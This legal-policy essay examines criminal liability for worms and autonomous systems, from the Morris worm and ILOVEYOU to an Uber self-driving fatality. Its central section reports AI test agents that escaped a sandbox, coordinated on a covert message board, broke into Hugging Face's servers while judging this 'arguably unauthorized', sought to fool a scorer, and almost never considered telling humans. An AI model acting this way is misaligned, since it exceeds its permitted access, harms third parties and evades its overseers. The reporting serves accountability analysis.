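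The Second Circuit disagreed, holding that the government had to prove that Morris intended to access the computers without authorization, but not that he intended any damage. The 1984 version of the law had put the word "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress changed it to "intentionally" and put it only before the access. Congress wanted to protect people who open someone else's files by accident, a concern about access rather than damage. Morris had some support in a Senate report that described the provision as aimed at people who intentionally damage data, and in a House report that called it a "malicious damage" felony. But the court found the statute's wording and structure more persuasive.

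On that reading, the case against Morris was strong, because he wrote the worm to get into other people's computers, even though he didn't mean to crash them. He also argued that he had only exceeded his authorised access, since he had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court replied that permission to use some computers on a network did not cover all the others, which included machines at NASA and on military bases.

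In effect, the court made a deliberate trespasser strictly liable for the damage that followed. Polinsky and Shavell's objection to strict criminal liability, that it imprisons people who behaved reasonably, is weak here because breaking into thousands of computers is unreasonable.

The trial court gave Morris three years of probation instead of prison, fined him $10,050, and ordered him to do 400 hours of community service and pay the costs of his supervision. If the worm caused between $100,000 and $10 million in losses, the fine was between 10 percent and 0.1 percent of the harm. By Becker's formula, that is too low even if every offender is caught, although the felony conviction and front-page scandal were also punishments. The FBI says the worm inspired a new generation of hackers.

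### How Congress rewrote the offence

In 1994 Congress changed this part of the Act to cover only people who damaged computers intentionally or recklessly. Somebody who broke in and did harm through mere carelessness no longer committed this offence. Congress reversed that in 1996. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained that "it is the intentional act of trespass that makes the conduct criminal". Otherwise, it said, hackers could break into computers knowing that they would escape punishment for any damage they hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly.

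The 1996 amendment created three levels of offence, which remain in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Someone who knowingly transmits a program and intentionally causes damage with it can get up to ten years in prison for a first offence. Someone who intentionally enters a computer without authorization and recklessly damages it can get up to five. Both maximums apply only if the harm is serious enough, such as when it costs victims $5,000 or affects ten computers within a year. A trespasser who causes damage and loss without being reckless can get up to one year.

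A student who repeated Morris's experiment today would probably be charged with reckless damage. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reports that a Cornell commission found Morris had shown "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences and called the release a "juvenile act". Recklessness would be harder to prove against someone who had tested the program carefully and still got a number wrong, but that person could be convicted of the lesser offence.

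### ILOVEYOU: a suspect and no crime

On May 4, 2000, a program called ILOVEYOU began spreading around the world by email, overloading company mail systems. CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook* put the damage at up to $10 billion. The program affected most US federal agencies and damaged systems and files at some of them, according to GAO's *Information Security* (2000). Many people called it a virus because it relied on recipients to open an attachment, but like a worm, it then mailed itself to others.

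Within days, internet providers traced ILOVEYOU to a telephone line in the Manila apartment of Onel de Guzman, a former computing student. His college had rejected his thesis proposal for a program that would steal internet passwords, and his teachers noticed that the worm had the same feature. Philippine agents raided the apartment on May 8 and took 17 diskettes but found no computer or modem.

They then spent more than a month looking for a law he had broken. The Philippines had no statute on computer crime, so they tried a 1998 law against the fraudulent use of "access devices" such as credit cards and passwords, which carried up to 20 years in prison. This was a sensible guess, since ILOVEYOU tried to collect passwords. But the government's chief state counsel, Elmer Bautista, advised that the law contained nothing about hacking (*Philippine Law Not Applicable in 'Love Bug' Case, Official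 Rules*, Los Angeles Times). In August the justice department dropped the case because it agreed that the 1998 law did not apply and found too little evidence to charge him with theft.

The president had signed a law against hacking in June, but it couldn't be applied to something done in May. Cutler (2000), in the Voice of America report *Philippines / Cyber Law*, said the bill had been introduced four years earlier. *lack of law for love bug case*, a news item from the law firm Pinsent Masons, raised the possibility of extraditing a suspect to another affected country. But extradition treaties generally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so a gap in Philippine law could also prevent a trial in the United States.

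De Guzman said at the time that he might have released the program by accident, and refused to say whether he had written it. Twenty years later, according to the Philippine technology site NoypiGeeks, he admitted to the BBC that he had written the program. He had wanted free internet access. By the time he admitted this, he was repairing phones in Manila.

This is a difficult case for a16z's claim that existing law is general enough to adapt to new technology. Laws against theft and card fraud could not be stretched to cover a program that had disrupted offices all over the world. a16z could answer that the Philippines fixed the gap within weeks, and that legislatures only have to do this once. That is a fair answer if the first offence does little damage. It is weaker if one release can cause billions of dollars in damage before a legislature discovers that a law is missing.

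### Conficker: a crime and no convicted author

Conficker, which security researchers first saw in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. By then many countries, including the United States, had laws that plainly covered it, but it was difficult to find out who had written it. In February 2009 Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the people responsible. Nobody is known to have collected the money.

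Rewards are meant to make punishment more likely by paying for the kind of information that slipped out and exposed Morris. His friends knew what he had done and had nothing to gain from keeping it secret. But a criminal's associates may share the profits or fear him, and they may live where the police take little interest.

In 2011 Ukraine's security service announced raids on a group that it said had used Conficker to spread fake antivirus software. American officials put the losses from the fraud at about $72 million. But those cases were about the fraud, and no court is publicly known to have convicted anyone of writing the worm.

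Most of the protection came from engineers. Before the worm appeared, Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw it relied on, and a group of companies and internet organisations later worked to cut the infected machines off from their controllers. Society could bear the harm partly because the worm's authors used some of those machines for spam and fraud but never attempted the large attack that many experts feared.

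| Condition | Morris worm (1988) | ILOVEYOU (2000) | Conficker (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices | Yes, within hours | Yes, at once | Yes |
| Traced to a person | Yes, after a friend's slip | Yes, within days | No author publicly proved |
| Within a court's reach | Yes | Yes, in the Philippines | Unknown |
| Covered by an offence | Yes, under an untested law | No | Yes, in many countries |
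| Penalty deters others | Doubtful: small fine, no prison | No penalty | No penalty for writing it |
| Society can bear the harm | Yes | Yes, at a very high cost | Yes, partly by luck |

### How far a worm resembles an AI agent

A worm can keep spreading after its author wants it to stop. Morris tried to stop his within hours and failed, and Conficker kept turning up on old machines years after its release. Similarly, if an AI agent copied itself to other people's computers, arresting whoever started it would not switch off the copies. Morris's worm copied itself excessively because of a feature he had added to keep administrators from blocking it. An operator who tells an agent to keep going whatever gets in its way takes a similar risk, and a prosecutor could reasonably cite that instruction as evidence of recklessness.

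A worm has a fixed set of methods. Once engineers had repaired the flaws that the Morris worm used, it could not look for new ones, whereas a capable AI agent might try something else. The two days university staff spent stopping the worm may therefore be a poor guide to how much work it would take to stop such an agent.

For a court, the most important difference is that a worm's author writes each instruction, while an agent's operator may write only a sentence describing the task and leave the agent to work out the steps. Morris chose the number seven, and anyone who understood the program could have worked out that it might copy itself too often. He also wrote the part that broke into computers, which is why the prosecution could prove intent. If an agent breaks into a computer when its operator neither asked for nor expected it, the operator lacks the intent for which Morris was convicted.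 The Second Circuit held people responsible for unintended damage after an intended trespass, but it noted that Congress had chosen the word "intentionally" to leave out "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Its ruling is therefore much less useful against a company like OpenAI, whose agents broke into other organisations' systems without anyone telling them to.

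## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: a known company and no intent

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. OpenAI named itself eight days after the breach ended, whereas investigators had needed a friend's slip of the tongue to identify Morris. OpenAI later published a long account of what its agents had done. By early December, no prosecutor had announced charges against the company or anyone who worked there.

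### The test and the warning signs

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. For each task, an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the test with weaker safeguards than its released products have, to learn what the models could do. OpenAI relied on a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other.

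Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. The agents still rarely gave up. Those 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the ones they discussed with each other during the incident.

The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate with each other. OpenAI's technical report traces their communication to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note on an internal file service asking other agents for a file it could not reach. Other agents found the note and began using the service as a message board. By May 26 some agents had also reached the internet. Around that time an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the board.

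On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the file service. Responders then found that someone had gained administrator control of the service, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. It now concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

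### The breach and its discovery

On July 8 the agents set up a new message board and again got out of the test environment. OpenAI let three outside researchers study what followed. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

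On July 10 an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them. Between July 11 and July 13 the agents got into the company's own systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of finding each other, so they did not need to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they expected to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

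The agents' written reasoning would be damning if a person had produced it. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents recognised the activity as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they expected the research to be useful and were inclined to help other agents. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that an agent considered whether to notify a human in only six of 1,300 transcripts, and did not do so in any of the six.

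Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's security team to agents that had broken into part of OpenAI's internal network. The team compared evidence with Hugging Face on July 20 and found that the stolen credentials matched and that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI made its findings public on July 21. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the FBI had heard about the attack before OpenAI noticed it.

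OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports on August 26. The researchers were unpaid, but they spent only six days at OpenAI and mostly studied the week from July 7 to July 13. Their scope did not include the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's handling of the affair. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI to learn what its staff knew and when. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the company has not published the instructions it gave the agents, which a prosecutor would want to read first.

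### Other companies' agents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations after a configuration error left test environments connected to the internet, and it later reported a fourth incident. Meta blamed a similar error when one of its models hacked another company during testing. According to *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026), Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, but this became public only when *The Wall Street Journal* reported it in September.

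Outside researchers also found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share test answers. OpenAI had disclosed neither incident, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had admitted its models had accessed Australian government systems. This was one of the cases that led Johnson (2026) to call such incidents "seemingly routine" in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*.

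These cases suggest that harm by a large company's agents may be harder to notice than it seems. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that two of the first three organisations Claude broke into had not detected the break-in. If one victim in three notices, and every later step towards punishment succeeds, then p is 1/3 and Bentham's formula gives a fine of three times the harm. Three victims are too few to establish a rate. However, the agents in these cases belonged to well-known companies that keep records of what their agents do, so other operators' agents may well be harder to detect.

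Investigators also learned of several incidents only because the companies searched their own records and published what they found. Severe punishment would give companies a reason not to look. A legal duty to report such incidents would reduce this problem, but existing duties are narrow. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which *Media Monitor* describes as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. These laws probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

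### Who at OpenAI broke the law?

The obvious statute to apply is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which a jury convicted Morris. It criminalizes intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. The agents got into Hugging Face's computers without permission and took private code.

The difficulty is proving state of mind. Under Justice Department policy, which Johnson quotes, prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorized. In this case, they would have to show that somebody at OpenAI knew between July 10 and July 13 that agents were entering Hugging Face's systems without its consent, and that the same person meant it to happen. OpenAI's account mentions several groups of people who knew something.

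| When | Who | What they knew | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using the message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | No sign that they expected or wanted a break-in |
| June 27 | On-call responders | Agents were probing OpenAI's research network | The network belonged to OpenAI |
| July 5–7 | Security staff and leaders | An internal service had come under unauthorized control | They thought they had dealt with the problem before tests resumed |
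| July 8–13 | Staff running the test | Agents were trying to break into the test's own targets | OpenAI had permitted those attacks, and no one is reported to have known of others |
| July 19–21 | Security staff | Agents had attacked Hugging Face | The breach was over |

None of these people fits the offence. This does not look like deliberate ignorance either, because OpenAI says the responders investigated and misjudged what they found. But this assessment relies on the company's own account, and a single email could change it.

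In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that a company knows everything its employees collectively know, even if no single employee knows all of it. A prosecutor might use this rule to help show that OpenAI knew its agents could escape and were attacking computers they were not supposed to access. The rule would not show that OpenAI intended them to break into Hugging Face, because courts have been more reluctant to combine several employees' states of mind into a criminal intent that none of them had.

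The evidence on OpenAI's machines could give a person a guilty mind only if that person had read it. According to the company's technical report, an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file on May 13, and other agents used such credentials to create pages on the site on May 26. The company says it has no evidence connecting the May 26 activity with the July attack. Anyone who had read those records in May would have had good reason to worry about Hugging Face in particular, but there is no indication that anyone did.

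### The argument from recklessness

Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think a case based on recklessness is plausible. The Act makes it an offence to recklessly damage a computer. OpenAI deliberately weakened the safeguards on highly capable models, told them to exploit software, and left them a limited connection to the outside world. A prosecutor could call that a conscious disregard of an obvious risk.

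OpenAI also concluded in its report that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the attack as unsafe, but they weren't running during the test. Its researchers had a sensible reason to turn off the safeguards that make a model refuse to hack, because they can't measure what a model is capable of if it refuses. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that intervenes only when the agent attacks someone else's server. The company also found that it had rewarded models for getting around restrictions in some training runs, which may have made this behaviour more likely.

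A jury might well find much of this careless, and perhaps reckless. A defendant can be guilty of causing the damage recklessly, but only if they intended to enter the computer without authorization. Morris did intend this, whereas OpenAI intended its agents to attack targets it had set up for them.

Cohen and colleagues cite a civil case that comes closer, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars, N.A., Inc.* (2021). A court let a claim under the Act proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had caused unintended damage, but the company had meant to access its customers' cars. The case supports holding a company responsible for unplanned damage but, like Morris's, doesn't address access that was itself unplanned.

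The firm advises clients to record every decision to weaken a safeguard, including the risk assessment and who approved it, because such a record can be a good defence against a charge of recklessness. This is sound legal advice, and it may make some engineers think harder. But the record would also protect a company that documents its decision and then runs the same test anyway.

### If the agents had been employees

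At a Senate hearing in late September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested taking any detailed report on the attack and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

Ohm is right that if 700 employees had shared stolen passwords, broken into a competitor and written that the break-in was arguably unauthorized, prosecutors would have had little trouble charging them. It seems odd that a company can escape liability by giving the work to software. But replacing the agents with employees also adds what the prosecution lacks, a person with a guilty mind. The thought experiment is therefore a strong argument that the law has a gap, but it does little to show that OpenAI has committed a crime.

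Even if the agents had been human employees, the company's guilt would be uncertain. *Respondeat superior* covers only crimes that at least partly serve the company, and OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out what its models could do. Employees who cheated on such a test, then burgled another firm to hide the cheating, would defeat its purpose. A prosecutor could reply that they were still trying to complete a task the company had set them, and courts often interpret the benefit requirement broadly. Still, the doctrine applies less clearly here than to the railroad manager who paid rebates to win business.

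Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current Act. He was also unsure that amending it would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. An amendment aimed at AI agents would not be neutral, and one that covered all software would criminalize many programming mistakes unless it distinguished rogue agents from ordinary programs with bugs.

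Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, sees more room for a prosecution. The first company whose agents did this could say it hadn't known they were capable of it, but Kajunju argues that no company can say so after a second, third or fourth incident. Much the same reasoning exposed Marjorie Knoller to a murder charge after some thirty incidents with her dogs. Jack Nelson, a security officer and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, draws an analogy to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked and is responsible for what the tiger does, even without intending it.

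This argument is weaker against the companies than the long list of incidents suggests, because many of the repetitions took place before the industry learned of the Hugging Face attack. Google's incident and OpenAI's attacks on the wiki and RubyGems happened in May, and Anthropic found its cases by looking back through old records. Kajunju's point is much stronger against a company whose agents break into somebody's computers after July 2026, particularly if it is still running tests without monitoring them.

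Even then, repetition mainly proves that the company knew of a risk. That was enough for the charge against Knoller, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires that the defendant meant to get into the computer. Someone who knows that a dog may jump the fence doesn't necessarily mean for it to enter the neighbour's garden. If an operator started an agent knowing that it was practically certain to break in, a court might treat that as intent, but a handful of incidents among tens of thousands of test runs falls far short of showing such certainty. Bailey therefore interprets the existing statute better, though Kajunju may be closer to right about what companies deserve to be blamed for.

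### What federal officials have said

According to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing in September that rogue AI was "the new frontier". He said the bureau should pursue people who created such models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act", but should not punish those who lawfully built something that a criminal later altered.

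Patel's two categories do not cover what happened in July, because OpenAI did not build its model to commit crimes and no criminal altered it. Read literally, they mean the FBI would not investigate any of the companies whose agents broke into other organisations during tests. In Becker's terms, the chance of criminal punishment for this kind of accident would be zero, so a larger penalty would not make companies test their agents more carefully.

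Attorney General Todd Blanche has been less specific. According to Tucker, Blanche does not plan for the Justice Department to regulate AI, but has promised to investigate anyone in the field who breaks the criminal law. This leaves the department free to act but does not indicate whether it thinks anyone has broken the law. An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 directs the attorney general to prioritize Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order addresses misuse, where there is already a person with criminal intent to prosecute.

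Former prosecutors disagree about how much further the department could go. Michael Zweiback, who once led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the department has statutes it could use against a company that was reckless in testing its agents, and would have to decide whether to make an example of a company. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought it "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies had intended the hacks. As of late September, the FBI had not announced an investigation. By early December, no court had ruled on whether the Act covers a break-in that an AI agent carried out without instructions.

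### Responses other than prosecution

Hugging Face treated OpenAI more as a partner that owed it something than as a criminal. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, met OpenAI executives and asked for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences, and for details of the hack for others in the industry to study. Hugging Face chose not to sue. The two companies had a commercial relationship, and a victim that needs information from the attacker may get it sooner by cooperating. But a private settlement does little for the next victim, who may have less to bargain with.

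Without a court order, OpenAI also stopped all training of the research model, delayed the release of its next major model and said it would slow development while it rebuilt its security. These measures may have cost more than any plausible fine for the damage to Hugging Face. That fits Nagin's observation that people are deterred by disgrace as well as by the sentence. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes, so it had a great deal of reputation to lose, much more than an obscure operator would have.

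Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported on September 30 that OpenAI was being sued over its agents' attacks, while Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act only if a violation of it harmed them, so they would still have to prove intent. A negligence claim avoids this problem because the plaintiff has to show only that the company took too little care, for which the missing monitor would be important evidence, and that harm resulted.

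Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supports this route. He told a House committee on September 15 that the best way to guarantee safety was to make developers "liable for what they build and generate", and he opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Like a16z, he argues for accountability after the fact, but he would put the burden on developers. This works well enough for OpenAI, which can pay for the damage done to Hugging Face. If a similar attack shut down a hospital network, even a rich company might not be able to compensate the victims fully.

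State officials first demanded information. In early August, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led a coalition of 15 states that wrote to OpenAI, complaining that the company had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Alabama went further on August 24 and issued a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General (2026) described as part of an investigation into OpenAI's lack of oversight and adequate safeguards. In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an inquiry and gave OpenAI until October 1 to hand over internal communications about the attack.

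The states are relying on consumer protection law, which forbids unfair and deceptive business practices and usually doesn't require proof that anyone meant harm. MLex (2026) reports doubts about whether that law fits this case. OpenAI had never sold the research model, and Hugging Face was not harmed as a consumer of it. A state could argue that OpenAI misled its customers about how safely it works, but the state would need to find a false statement. The subpoenas may be more useful for the documents they produce, including any that show what the staff in the table above knew.

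The European Union's AI Act requires AI developers to assess and reduce certain risks, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026. The office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' break-ins because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, and the Commission says it is still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

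The Commission could ask whether OpenAI had assessed the risk of an escape and taken adequate steps against it, without having to find an employee who wanted to hack Hugging Face. The events of May and June would be central to the answer. The fine can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales, so the maximum depends on the size of the firm rather than on a victim's losses.

But the Act exempts research, and both companies' agents were in tests when they escaped. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the law covers these incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. There is a reasonable case for letting a laboratory experiment with a model before selling it, as long as the experiment stays in the laboratory, but OpenAI's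 agents reached Hugging Face's servers.

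## The Uber crash in Tempe: charging the person nearest the machine

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI was watching them closely enough to stop them. Uber, by contrast, paid a safety driver to watch its self-driving test car and take over when the software failed. In March 2018 the car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but concluded that they had no case against Uber.

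### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was a Volvo that Uber had equipped with its own sensors and software. It was travelling at about 44 mph at night, on a lit road with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

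| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", meaning an unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
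| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, and began a one-second pause before any braking | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Began to steer |

The sensors worked, but each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane, although she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

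Uber had added the one-second pause because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The driver was supposed to deal with real emergencies, though the car gave no warning when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely by braking at no more than 7 metres per second squared.

By a rough calculation, that limit added about 6 metres to the car's stopping distance. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was doing 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Under Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it needed 19.3²/(2 × 7), or about 27 metres. Police found that the Volvo could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres.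 Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but far more slowly than 39 mph, its actual speed at impact.

The Volvo also had a built-in automatic braking system, which Uber turned off whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, got a similar one when it drove the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle.

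### The driver and her employer

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Streaming records show her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. Vasquez told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data contradicted this. Her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone, on the passenger seat (Newsday (2023)).

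The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber at length.

Uber put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, when it removed one to run more cars. Other developers, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two, as Fortune (2019) reported. A camera filmed the remaining driver, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, but had no experience in safety management.

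Uber also caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phone use between April 2017 and February 2018. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. Research on automation helps explain why drivers used their phones. People are bad at watching for rare failures, and they get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

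The investigators also held Herzberg and Arizona partly responsible. Herzberg had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood and was crossing the street illegally. Arizona let companies test cars on its roads without first reviewing their safety plans.

### One defendant

The county attorney's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. To avoid a conflict of interest, it asked prosecutors in Yavapai County to decide on charges. In a letter of March 4, 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the driver's case to Maricopa County. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that Polk's office did not explain its decision. Polk made the decision eight months before the NTSB published its full report on Uber's safety practices.

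Prosecuting Uber would have been difficult. *Respondeat superior* would have been a poor fit, because Vasquez was not watching television for Uber's benefit. Uber's cars also had a much better record than Marjorie Knoller's dogs. The test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's.

Even so, the case for recklessness looks stronger against Uber than against OpenAI. Uber knew that its drivers encountered jaywalkers, because it trained them with motorised dummies, and it knew that some drivers looked at their phones. It still turned off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and cut the number of operators in the car from two to one. A jury might have acquitted the company, as one acquitted Ford over the Pinto, but it is hard to see why there was no basis even for a charge.

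In September 2020 Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which, according to the television station KTNV, carried a minimum of one year in prison. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. If she completes probation, the court can reduce the felony to a misdemeanour.

### The moral crumple zone

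Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that people who work with automated systems can serve a similar purpose to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the blame falls on a person who had little control over it. This protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

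Vasquez fits this description in some ways. She did not write the software, turn off the brakes or decide that one person was enough. Uber hired her to sit through long periods when nothing went wrong and be alert when something did, which most people do poorly. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in that position to respond instantly.

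But Vasquez had a clear view of the road, a brake pedal and at least two seconds to react. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. That is a convincing reason to charge her. A driver whose attention had drifted after hours of monotony would be a much better example of a moral crumple zone than one who had a television show playing.

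Her guilt does not make Uber innocent, because more than one party can be to blame for a death. Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, said that with only one employee in the car "it was not a question of if but when it was going to happen". He had a client to defend, but the 18 drivers Uber had already caught are evidence for his claim. If Vasquez had turned down the job, Uber would have put someone else in the seat under the same lax supervision. Prosecutors were right to charge her, but they did not charge Uber, which could have done the most to prevent another death.

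Companies that run AI agents could easily create a similar position. An employee who has to approve thousands of an agent's actions a day will soon approve them without reading them. If courts then punish only that employee when the agent does harm, the company can shield itself from criminal liability just by paying one person's salary.

### What a company would learn

Consider a company with 40 test cars, the number Uber kept in Tempe, that is deciding whether to put a second person in each. Suppose that this costs $60,000 a car, or $2.4 million a year, and lowers the chance of a fatal crash by five percentage points a year. These costs and probabilities are invented. The second person is then worth paying for if a death would cost the company more than

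$2.4 million / 0.05 = $48 million.

Convicting the driver costs the company almost nothing, and a $10 million settlement with the victim's family would not be enough to change this calculation. A company that cared only about money would therefore leave the seat empty.

The conviction might deter other safety drivers from looking away from the road, but a camera can probably deter them more. After the crash, Uber installed one that sounds a chime when a driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. That makes getting caught nearly certain, which matters most for deterrence if Nagin is right.

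Uber made this change without being prosecuted. It stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. A week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state, and Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reported. When it resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, it had put the second person back in the car and set up a safety department. It had also moved its radars to another frequency so that the Volvo's own automatic braking could stay on. These changes took nine months, so the safeguards had been feasible before Herzberg died. The loss of access to public roads and the damage to its reputation probably cost Uber far more than the settlement.

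### Tesla's drivers and Tesla

Most automated driving now happens in privately owned cars, where the owner is the person nearest the machine. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In 2022 California prosecutors charged a driver with vehicular manslaughter after a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in December 2019 and killed two people. It was believed to be the first felony case against someone using a partly automated driving system.

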